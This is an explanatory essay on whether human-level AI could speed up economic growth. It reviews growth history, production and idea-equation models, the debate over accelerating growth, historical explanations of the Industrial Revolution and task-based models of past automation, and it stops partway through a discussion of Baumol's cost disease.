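# Human-level AI and economic growth: does the reasoning from history transfer?

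## Growth, living standards and the terms a reader needs

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. Output per person in the richest countries has risen for about two centuries. A common explanation is that human intelligence produced new ideas, which made work more productive. AI developers are now trying to build systems that match human intelligence. If they succeed, will growth speed up, and by how much?

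Living standards are what people can consume and enjoy. Economists usually approximate them with gross domestic product (GDP) per person, adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* defines GDP per person as the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year, divided by its population. This measure leaves out a good deal, most importantly health. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, says that better health or clean energy from AI-based research might matter more to people than the extra output.

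### The growth record

For most of history, income per person barely changed. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2015) compiled the figures below for Western Europe and the United States from the work of Angus Maddison, an economic historian who reconstructed incomes back to the year 1.

| Year | GDP per person (1990 dollars) | Average growth since the previous date (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
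| 1 | 590 | – |
| 1000 | 420 | −0.03 |
| 1500 | 780 | 0.12 |
| 1820 | 1,240 | 0.15 |
| 1900 | 3,350 | 1.24 |
| 2006 | 26,200 | 1.94 |

Income in this region roughly doubled over eighteen centuries, then rose more than twentyfold in less than two centuries. World income followed the same pattern at a lower level. The OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy* reports that income per person did not grow during the first millennium and rose by about 50 percent between 1000 and 1820. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announced an update of Maddison's data, there were pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy began to accelerate only afterwards. By 2020, average income was about 13.7 times its 1820 level.

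DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, estimates that world output per person grew by perhaps 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1800, about 1 percent a year in the nineteenth century and about 2 percent a year in the twentieth. At 0.15 percent a year, income takes more than 460 years to double. The older figures are reconstructed from sparse records, so their second digit is unreliable, but the acceleration is more certain.

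Most models of the long stagnation start with a fixed supply of land, so each additional person adds less to the harvest than the one before. Better farming then leads to a larger population with about the same standard of living. This fits the data for Western Europe and the United States, where the population grew from about 19 million to 125 million between the year 1 and 1820, while income per person only doubled.

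Economists most often cite the growth record of the United States. GDP per person there rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars), or about 2 percent a year. Jones finds that growth averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. The Great Depression cut income per person by nearly 20 percent in four years, yet by 1939 the economy had passed its earlier peak. In a more recent essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) still describes US growth as stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

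This record supports two different expectations. Since 1870 the growth rate has hardly changed, whatever people invented, but over two thousand years it has risen from about zero to 2 percent. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, take the longer view and conclude that economists have no reason to rule out another acceleration. That inference is fair but limited, because the Industrial Revolution shows that growth rates can change without showing whether AI can change them.

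Small differences in the growth rate matter because growth compounds. For each of four growth rates, the table shows how long an economy takes to double and how large it is after 25 years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 5 percent | 14 years | 3.4 |
| 15 percent | 5 years | 33 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 706 |

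Average income doubles in about 35 years if it grows 2 percent a year, and in less than three years if it grows 30 percent a year. Strictly speaking, explosive growth is growth whose rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last, but some authors use the term for any rate above 30 percent a year.

### Capital, labour and technology

To say where growth comes from, economists write output as a function of what goes into it. A standard version of this production function is

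Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output. K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment). L is labour, which more careful versions adjust for education and skill. A is technology in a broad sense, meaning how much output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a value of about one third roughly fits the United States.

Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but with α at one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, because each worker can use only so many machines. The next doubling takes twice as much new capital and raises output by another 26 percent. Accumulating capital therefore cannot keep output per person growing for ever unless A rises too.

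Economists can't observe A directly, so they estimate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output. They call the result total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent. With α at one third, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

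Jones did this calculation for US private business from 1948 to 2013. Output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year, of which TFP accounted for 2.0 points, or 80 percent. Changes in the workforce, mainly more education, added 0.3 points, and a rising ratio of capital to output added 0.1. Jones attributes to TFP the growth from capital that firms install because technology has improved. A more traditional calculation attributes more of the growth to capital.

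TFP reflects new ideas along with everything else the calculation leaves out, such as how well an economy uses its talent. That can improve without any new machine or scientific discovery. Between 1960 and 2008, the share of American doctors and lawyers who were white men fell from 94 to 62 percent. Jones and three co-authors estimated that better matching of people to occupations explains 15 to 20 percent of the growth in output per worker over that period.

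The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to people for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other assets. In competitive markets, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, so under the formula above capital's share is α and labour's is 1−α.

In the series that Jones uses, labour's share averaged 65.8 percent between 1948 and 2000 and was 61.3 percent by 2012. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from 60 percent today. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a lower figure of 53.0 percent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. That series covers only nonfarm businesses, which account for about three quarters of GDP, and excludes general government and nonprofit institutions. Levels from different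 series are not directly comparable, but labour's share has fallen in both the Jones and the Bureau of Labor Statistics series.

### How easily one input replaces another

A left shoe is useless without a right one, so if a shop sold shoes singly and halved the price of left shoes, customers would still buy equal numbers of each. But if one of two brands of the same shoe becomes slightly cheaper, buyers switch to it.

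The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this difference as the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is 0 for left and right shoes and infinite for identical brands. If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and when one becomes cheap and plentiful, its share of spending falls. If σ is above 1, that share rises. If σ is exactly 1, the shares stay constant, as they do in the production function given earlier.

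Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, each producing one unit, and total output is 1. If a machine raises the output of one task a hundredfold and leaves the other unchanged, the effect on total output depends heavily on σ.

| σ between the two tasks | Total output afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 (left and right shoes) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| Infinite (identical brands) | 50.5 |

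If σ is 0.5, output cannot exceed 2 even with an unlimited supply of the first task. The unimproved task is then a weak link, meaning that it limits total output because nothing else can make up for it. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) uses the term this way for tasks with σ below 1.

The literature on AI uses two elasticities of substitution that are easily confused. The first is between capital and labour in the economy as a whole, and Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that it is no higher than 1 today. The second is between tasks, which are units of work such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 but note that published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Within a single task, they treat machines and people as perfect substitutes, so whichever is cheaper does the work. In such a model, automation replaces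 people completely in some tasks and makes the remaining tasks more valuable.

### Why growth and the labour share have been steady

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out two regularities of industrial economies. Output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over long periods, and labour receives a roughly constant share of income. Economists have built growth theory around these regularities, known as the Kaldor facts, ever since. The first has held up well in the United States, but the second looks weaker now that labour's share has declined over the past quarter century.

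Firms can build more machines every year, while the number of workers rises slowly if at all, yet this has not changed how capital and labour divide income. Trammell and Korinek attribute this to capital and labour being complements, or close to it, so that the scarcer of the two holds back production. Labour is scarcer, so inventors profit most from technology that lets an hour of work do what previously took longer. In rich countries, such technology has raised effective labour per person, meaning hours multiplied by what each hour can do, by about 2 percent a year.

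Capital then keeps pace with effective labour by itself. Suppose the number of workers is constant and the economy owns capital worth three years of output, close to the ratio Jones reports for the United States. Each year it saves 21 percent of output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out. The saving pays for new capital equal to 7 percent of the existing stock, so capital grows by a net 2 percent. If capital rose to three and a half years of output, the same saving would add 6 percent to the stock, and capital would grow by only 1 percent, which would let effective labour catch up. Capital, effective labour and output all end up growing at 2 percent, and the division of income does not change.

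Wages rise along with output for a related reason. When new technology makes machines more profitable, investors build more of them until the return falls back to its usual level. The supply of workers can't be expanded in the same way when wages rise, so over the long run the gains go to labour. Korinek and colleagues stress that this takes time. Capital adjusts slowly, so over a few years its owners keep part of the gain.

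The whole account depends on labour being an input that people cannot build. A machine that could do a worker's job at a competitive cost would make this untrue for that job, which is why economists regard advanced AI as more than another improvement in equipment.

### What human-level AI would and would not do

Human-level AI is AI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Trammell and Korinek define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common term, in almost the same way. In much of the public argument about growth, people don't distinguish between three things such a system might do.

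Doing all cognitive work means doing everything a person could do through a computer, including writing, analysing, programming, managing and advising, but not wiring a house. Korinek and colleagues class management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive occupations and treat construction workers and electricians as not directly exposed. Even in their most extreme scenario, AI performs just under half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

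Full automation means that machines do all work. This requires robots as well as AI, at a cost low enough to compete with wages. Jones therefore distinguishes AI for cognitive tasks from AI with advanced robots for physical tasks. Only full automation completely removes human labour as a limit on production.

Doing research means producing the new ideas that raise A. It overlaps with cognitive work but also includes physical tasks, such as a chemist's laboratory work. Korinek and colleagues assume that these physical tasks limit research even after AI takes over much of the thinking. Automating all production could let machines make more machines, while automating research could lead to better ones. Trammell and Korinek find that the two kinds of automation lead to rapid growth under different conditions.

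### The range of answers

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025), a table of published forecasts, lists extra growth of 0.1 to 0.6 points a year from the consultancy McKinsey, 1.5 points from the bank Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate over the next 75 years, but so slowly that output in 2060 is only 19 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is growing 15 percent a year by 2030. Trammell and Korinek describe growth that accelerates without bound if machines can do all work, technology keeps improving and natural resources do not limit growth, but they do not say how likely this is. Some of the spread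 arises because Acemoglu assumes AI that takes over a small part of the economy's tasks, while Trammell and Korinek assume AI that takes over all of them. Better forecasts of the technology would not resolve the disagreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

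## Establish what history credits to human intelligence

Many people who expect human-level AI to speed up growth argue from history. They say progress sped up as the number of human minds grew, and that a large number of artificial minds would speed it up again. The historical record supports part of this argument, but it also includes a century in which the number of researchers rose sharply while growth stayed steady, and tens of thousands of years in which people much like us invented very little.

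### Why more minds could mean faster growth

An idea differs from most goods because any number of people can use it at once. Only one farmer can drive a particular tractor at a time, but every farmer in the world can follow the same method of rotating crops. Economists therefore call ideas nonrival. Paul Romer made this property central to growth theory in a 1990 article, *Endogenous Technological Change*, and later received a Nobel prize for the work.

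Because inventions are nonrival, a larger population can give each person more of them to use. If a population doubles and produces twice as much bread and twice as many inventions, each person has the same amount of bread as before but can use twice as many inventions.

This holds for people who can learn from one another, so it doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the example of Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Belgium is rich because its people have the skills and institutions to use technology from other countries.

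Economists summarise the argument in an idea equation:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, as in the production function.
- L is research effort, usually the number of people looking for new ideas. AI systems that could do research would add to it.
- λ measures the gains from more effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work.
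- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, past discoveries make no difference to the growth rate. If it is 1, a tenfold rise in A cuts the growth rate to a tenth.
- δ covers everything else that makes researchers productive, such as education or good laws.

In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy gives an example that fits the case where β is 1. A culinary scientist invents one new recipe a year, which is 10 percent growth when ten recipes exist but 1 percent when there are a hundred.

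So if β is above zero, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing too:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of L

This is semi-endogenous growth. The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. If it is one half, research effort must grow 4 percent a year to keep technology growing at 2 percent, and a permanent doubling of effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 41 percent.

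### A million years of population

Kremer turned this argument into a prediction about population. In his simplest model, everyone is a potential inventor, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Like most models of the long stagnation, it also assumes that better technology led to more people and left income per person about the same. The growth rate of population should then be proportional to its size, so a world with twice as many people should grow twice as fast. Under exponential growth, the rate would be the same at any size.

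The population figures come from earlier compilations. Each row shows average growth from its date to the next date in the full series, which has more dates than the table.

| Year | World population (millions) | Growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 170 | 0.056 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
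| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 |

Across 37 periods, population growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people. The fitted line ran almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62 percent when Kremer gave longer periods more weight, which reduces the influence of the twentieth century.

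A growth rate proportional to size leads to an absurd conclusion if it continues. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to population data and calculated, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that actual population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

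The fuller version of Kremer's model allows for this slowdown. Populations can grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than that, income per person rises. Richer parents then have fewer children. In this account, the same process first produced more people and later higher living standards.

The fuller model also allows ideas to get harder to find. Suppose that technology grows 2 percent a year and population 1 percent in the modern period, that population growth was proportional to population in earlier times, and that land earns a third of income. Then λ is 1.2 and β is 0.6. Growth could still accelerate in the past because each 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supported about 3 percent more people, and the extra inventors more than made up for ideas being harder to find.

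The population record is hard to explain if technology sped itself up and the number of people made no difference. To match the record, a doubling of technology would have to make technology grow about eight times as fast. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything like that much.

A second test compares regions that lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If people everywhere started with similar technology and population density, larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced further by the time of Columbus. The last column shows the densities the model predicts when Kremer sets it to match the Old World.

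| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Mayans had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. The peoples of Australia hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked the mainland's spear-throwers and boomerangs. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The probability that the four larger regions would fall into this order at random is 1 in 24.

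This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of cases, and the model's predicted population density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimated density. The regions also differed in ways other than size. Jared Diamond has argued that Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would have helped it whatever its population.

### How far to trust the early figures

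The long series is less reliable than it looks. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources and concluded that the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the main data set, acknowledged half-jokingly in a passage quoted by Roodman that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

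A modest error in the population estimate for the year 1 could account for the apparent acceleration in growth. In the table, population grew about 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and about 0.06 percent a year from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was actually one and a half times the table's figure, growth in the later period drops to about 0.03 percent a year.

Kremer found similar results with three other population series, by Durand, Deevey and Clark. But What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that Durand only summarised other people's estimates, including Clark's. These checks are therefore less independent than they appear.

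Garfinkel argues that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well, and that the model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before then. If growth jumped once for reasons particular to that period, history offers much less reason to expect another acceleration.

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are mostly too noisy to use. But growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better, and Christiano thinks a continuous process fits that period better than a series of separate jumps. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that growth can accelerate even if the growth rate rises less than proportionally with the size of the economy. By Roodman's estimate, doubling world output has raised its growth rate by a bit less than half, and that would still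 lead to infinite output if it continued.

*A note on historical economic growth*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes the past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems about right, because the acceleration since 1500 is well established, but the claim that it continued a trend from the Stone Age depends on numbers nobody can check.

### Where the curve leads

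Two researchers have nevertheless projected such series forward. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides history into periods of steady exponential growth and fits three of them to world output since two million years BC.

| Period | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

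The economy grew more than a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before. Another change of similar size would make the world economy double every one to two and a half weeks. In the abstract of the later version of his paper, Hanson offers this kind of result only as a weak suggestion, which is sensible because there are so few transitions to learn from. The result also depends heavily on the formula. When Hanson simply added four exponential curves, the next doubling time came out between about 18 days and 4 years.

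The preferred model forecast that the industrial period's contribution would not overtake farming's until 2020, and that growth would eventually settle near 12 percent a year. This forecast can now be partly tested. By Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double up to 2019, longer than the roughly 15 years Hanson gave for the late twentieth century.

Roodman used a single continuous curve instead. The data start in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people producing $400 each, and end in 2019, with world output of about $74 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. In the model, growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, but random shocks also affect it, so a plague or a burst of invention changes all later growth. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

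Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. The date shows that a system that grows faster as it gets larger cannot do so for long before it changes or breaks down. The model is also inaccurate for the two periods that matter most here. When Roodman fitted it only to earlier data, it underestimated output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and it has overestimated growth since 1990.

Both projections depend on the early population figures, since estimates of ancient output are mostly population multiplied by a subsistence income. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still finds a median year of 2047, but notes that growth of 2.5 percent a year or less is a reasonable forecast based on present conditions. The paper argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, which leaves the steady growth of the past century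 to be explained.

### More researchers, the same growth

One explanation is that people stopped having more children as output rose. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes the earlier process as a loop in which ideas raised output, output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop ended around 1880 because families in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Growth in those countries stopped accelerating soon afterwards.

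Research effort still rose, as countries educated more people and employed more of them as researchers. If more researchers always meant faster growth, growth would have sped up, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that it did not.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers kept up that pace, about 35 percent growth a year, for decades, but they needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to do it. Clancy explains that Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, so it also reflects money that companies spent on equipment.

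An 18-fold rise in research effort over about four decades is roughly 7 percent a year. If λ is 1, β for chips is then about 0.2, and the returns to research are about 5. Ideas in this field got harder to find, but research effort had to grow only a fifth as fast as chips improved. A field can therefore need far more researchers and still gain a lot from each increase in their number.

The same pattern appears in farming and medicine. Research on corn and soybeans rose at least sixfold, and more than twentyfold if one counts only plant breeding and engineering, while yields improved no faster. In medicine, each clinical trial or published paper has tended to save fewer years of life over the long run. There are exceptions, such as long periods when wheat and cotton yields kept rising with constant research effort. According to a 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu that Clancy describes, the pattern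 also holds in machine learning, where the number of computer vision researchers rose tenfold without faster progress on standard tests. The thesis predates today's large language models.

Researchers also pursue goals that these measures miss. Crop scientists work on resistance to drought and pests as well as on yield. Clancy doubts this explains the result, because researchers would be as productive as before only if the share of corn research devoted to yields had fallen by 83 to 95 percent.

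Data on American firms pose a more serious challenge. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that patents per unit of research spending and staff have been rising. Firms with more patents still grow faster, but for a given growth in patents, the average firm now grows less than it used to. This suggests that the difficulty comes after the invention, when a firm tries to turn it into higher output.

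This difference matters a great deal for AI. If ideas are the bottleneck, a great many artificial researchers would relieve it. If the trouble lies in using ideas, more researchers would produce more ideas when firms already struggle to use the ones they have. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises this concern. Because companies can file more patents for legal reasons without inventing more, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and the newer work doesn't overturn the older finding. But it does weaken the inference that more research would lead to more growth.

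### What changed when inborn ability did not

Human intelligence can't literally be what caused growth, although the argument from history often credits it. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and for almost all of that time technology advanced extremely slowly, as *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out. Even if the modern human brain is only 40,000 years old, as some researchers believe, tens of thousands of years still passed with little progress. Evolution may have mattered in the distant past, but it can't explain why growth took off after 1820, because a handful of generations is far too short for it to have had that effect.

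This objection doesn't undermine Kremer's theory, because the theory relies on the number of minds and holds the ability of each one constant. It is weaker at explaining place and timing. China had a far larger population than Britain in 1750, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Economic historians offer several explanations, each giving intelligence a different role.

Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, emphasises useful knowledge. Craftsmen had long used many methods without knowing why they worked, which made the methods hard to improve. In eighteenth-century Europe, people who studied nature and people who made things began to exchange what they knew. Mokyr also stresses openness to change, since new methods threaten those who live by the old ones. Critics reply that some early textile machines needed little or no science. Mokyr's account works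 better for the later nineteenth century, when chemistry and electricity became important, and better still as an explanation of why growth continued.

Economists have also linked growth to education. In Oded Galor's theory, faster technological change made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and educate each one better. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared growth between 1960 and 2000 in 50 countries with their students' scores in international mathematics and science tests. Where scores were one standard deviation higher, income per person grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. Years of schooling made little difference once they accounted for test scores.

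This is the closest that growth economists have come to measuring the effect of cognitive ability on growth, but it is hard to apply to AI. The scores measure skills that people learned, mostly at school, and high-scoring countries may also have had better governments. A country whose workers gain skills can also catch up by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. Since the world as a whole can't do this, we can't use the same coefficient to predict what would happen if skill became abundant everywhere.

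Other economists give most credit to institutions, the laws and customs that determine whether people can keep what they earn from a new business or invention. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize for work on this question. The usual example is Korea, whose people shared a language, a history and much the same level of education when the country divided in 1945. South Koreans now have incomes more than twenty times those of North Koreans, a gap that differences in ability can hardly explain. But institutions explain the gap between two countries better than they explain progress at the technological frontier, since South Korea grew rich largely by using technology that others had invented.

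Robert Allen's explanation is that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable in eighteenth-century Britain to develop machines that used energy to save labour. The same machine could be profitable in England but a waste of money in France or India, where workers cost less. Inventors there might have been just as clever but had less reason to try. Jane Humphries and Judy Stephenson have disputed the wage figures, arguing that many British workers earned less than Allen assumed.

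In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people today have far more power over their surroundings than people had in ancient times, although their biology is almost the same. They conclude that this power comes from knowledge and tools, and that intelligence on its own is the wrong thing to measure. Their conclusion can hold even though minds made the tools, because each generation began with what earlier ones had left it, and much of that inheritance was equipment, working organisations and practical experience. It is still unclear how quickly a much larger number of minds could add to it.

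The table compares what human-level AI would contribute under each explanation.

| Source of growth | What human-level AI would supply | What it would not supply |
|---|---|---|
| More minds (Kremer) | Many more researchers | Physical experiments, or the time they take |
| Useful knowledge and openness (Mokyr) | Explanations of why things work, available to anyone | Willingness to give up old methods |
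| Schooling (Galor; Hanushek and Woessmann) | Skilled cognitive work, and teaching | Manual skills |
| Institutions (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson) | Cheaper legal and administrative work | Secure property rights and limits on rulers |
| Wages and energy prices (Allen) | A substitute for expensive office work | Cheap energy, which AI itself needs |
| Knowledge and tools (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Designs for new tools | Factories, and experience of using the tools |

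AI would supply something important in every row, but the number of minds is the main missing factor only in the first. The explanations are also compatible. In the idea equation, Mokyr's openness and good institutions would raise δ, the productivity of each researcher, while a larger population raises L. If a rise in δ explains most of the growth around 1800, a larger L would still help, but by less than the population record suggests.

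### Four conditions for the reasoning to transfer

The historical argument applies to AI only if machines can substitute for human minds. The thinkers in the historical record also ran experiments, built prototypes and persuaded others to use them. Human-level AI would supply only the thinking, and the remaining tasks could limit output. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that if a quarter of tasks limited output in this way, that could prevent growth of 30 percent a year.

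The number of artificial minds must also grow with output. The number of people did so until the late nineteenth century but has not since. AI could restore the connection, because a richer economy can build more computers and run more copies of a system. In Davidson's version of the loop, ideas raise output, output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. How quickly this happens depends on what an artificial worker costs. Epoch AI calculates that, at today's prices, the effective workforce could grow by more than 10 percent a year if running an artificial worker took about as much computation as a human brain performs. But the amount of computation needed is very uncertain, and robots would add to the cost.

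Third, the other inputs must keep up. In the farming age, scarce land kept income per person low for thousands of years, however many ideas people had. Epoch AI finds no such limit close today, and estimates that energy use could rise a thousandfold and urban land a hundredfold. But if energy use rose in step with output, an economy growing 30 percent a year would reach the thousandfold limit in about 26 years. Some inputs, such as laws, public trust and firms' willingness to reorganise, are also hard to buy at any price and don't automatically keep up with output.

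Finally, the gains must reach people. For most of history, better technology supported a larger population but hardly raised living standards. Machines also need resources, such as chips, buildings and electricity. An economy that spends its extra output on more machines can grow very fast while people consume little more than before.

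## Measure what past automation did to growth

Machines have taken over human work since the Industrial Revolution, yet income per person in the United States has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year since 1870. This steady growth is the main historical reason to expect little extra growth from AI. Electric motors, petrol engines and computers changed nearly every industry without changing the long-run growth rate, so AI may not change it either. Whether this argument holds depends on why the growth rate stayed the same and how much of that growth came from automation.

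### Why great inventions left growth near 2 percent

Economists call inventions like electricity general purpose technologies because almost every industry finds a use for them. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, estimates that past ones raised annual growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. In the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, for example, output per hour grew nearly 3 percent a year, about twice as fast as in the 2010s. These booms ended, and average growth barely changed over 150 years.

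The gains also arrived late. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the switch to electric factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business." Factory owners first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else as it was. Most of the benefit came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

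Official statistics can add to the delay. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which statisticians usually count as a cost rather than an investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the reorganised firms start to produce more. Syverson and two co-authors found that the initial understatement can last well over a decade. But this error only changes when growth shows up in the figures, so it can't explain why a 150-year average stayed the same.

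Jones suggests that the great inventions may instead have kept growth from slowing down. If ideas get harder to find throughout the economy, as they did in chip making, growth without electricity or computers might have fallen well below 2 percent. AI could then be the next invention that keeps growth at its usual rate for a while. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible. The growth rate alone can't show whether it is correct, because nobody has observed a modern economy without electricity. Economists have instead tried to estimate automation's contribution by modelling the process of automation.

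### An economy made of tasks

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira described production as a list of tasks, each of which either workers or machines could do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later added new tasks for people, and in 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used the approach to study AI. Jones and Tonetti build on this work in the March 2026 draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If all tasks are equally important, their model is

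Y = Z · (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ = (machine productivity in task i) · Kᵢ + (labour productivity in task i) · Lᵢ

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of one task. Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that firms use for that task. Z is anything that raises output in all tasks at once. With σ below 1, every task is a weak link, but within each task firms use machines or people, whichever is cheaper.

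Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks 60 invoices an hour, or 50 cents each. A machine that costs $50 an hour and checks 80 invoices is more expensive, at about 63 cents each. The firm will switch to the machine if an engineer gets it to check 125 invoices an hour, which lowers the cost to 40 cents. It will also switch if the clerk's wage rises to $40, even if the machine stays the same. Robert Allen uses the same reasoning to explain why Britain industrialised first.

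The clerks then look for other work, which has a large effect on output. In the earlier example with two tasks and σ at 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in one task raised total output from 1 to 1.98 while the workers stayed where they were. If the workers from the first task move to the second, they double its output, and total output rises to 3.92.

Nobody became better at the second task, but output per worker went up because the same workers crowded into fewer tasks. This is why automation works like making labour more productive. In the simplest case, where people are equally productive in every task,

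effective labour per worker is proportional to (1 / share of tasks that people still do)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3, halving the share of tasks that people do multiplies effective labour by about 2.7.

The opposite happens to capital. When firms spread the same machines over more tasks, each task gets fewer of them. In US private business since 1950, effective labour per worker has grown 2.3 percent a year, while the measured effectiveness of a unit of capital has fallen 1.0 percent a year, even though machines have obviously improved. Spreading machines over more tasks helps explain the fall, which Jones and Tonetti interpret as a sign of automation. The economist Alwyn Young had found the same pattern in 2025, using a different measure of output.

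### What gets cheap shrinks

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when it was written. Musicians' wages still have to rise roughly in line with other people's, or few would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to goods that factories make ever more efficiently. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people can't easily substitute one kind of good for another, a growing share of spending goes to the goods and services whose production improves most slowly.

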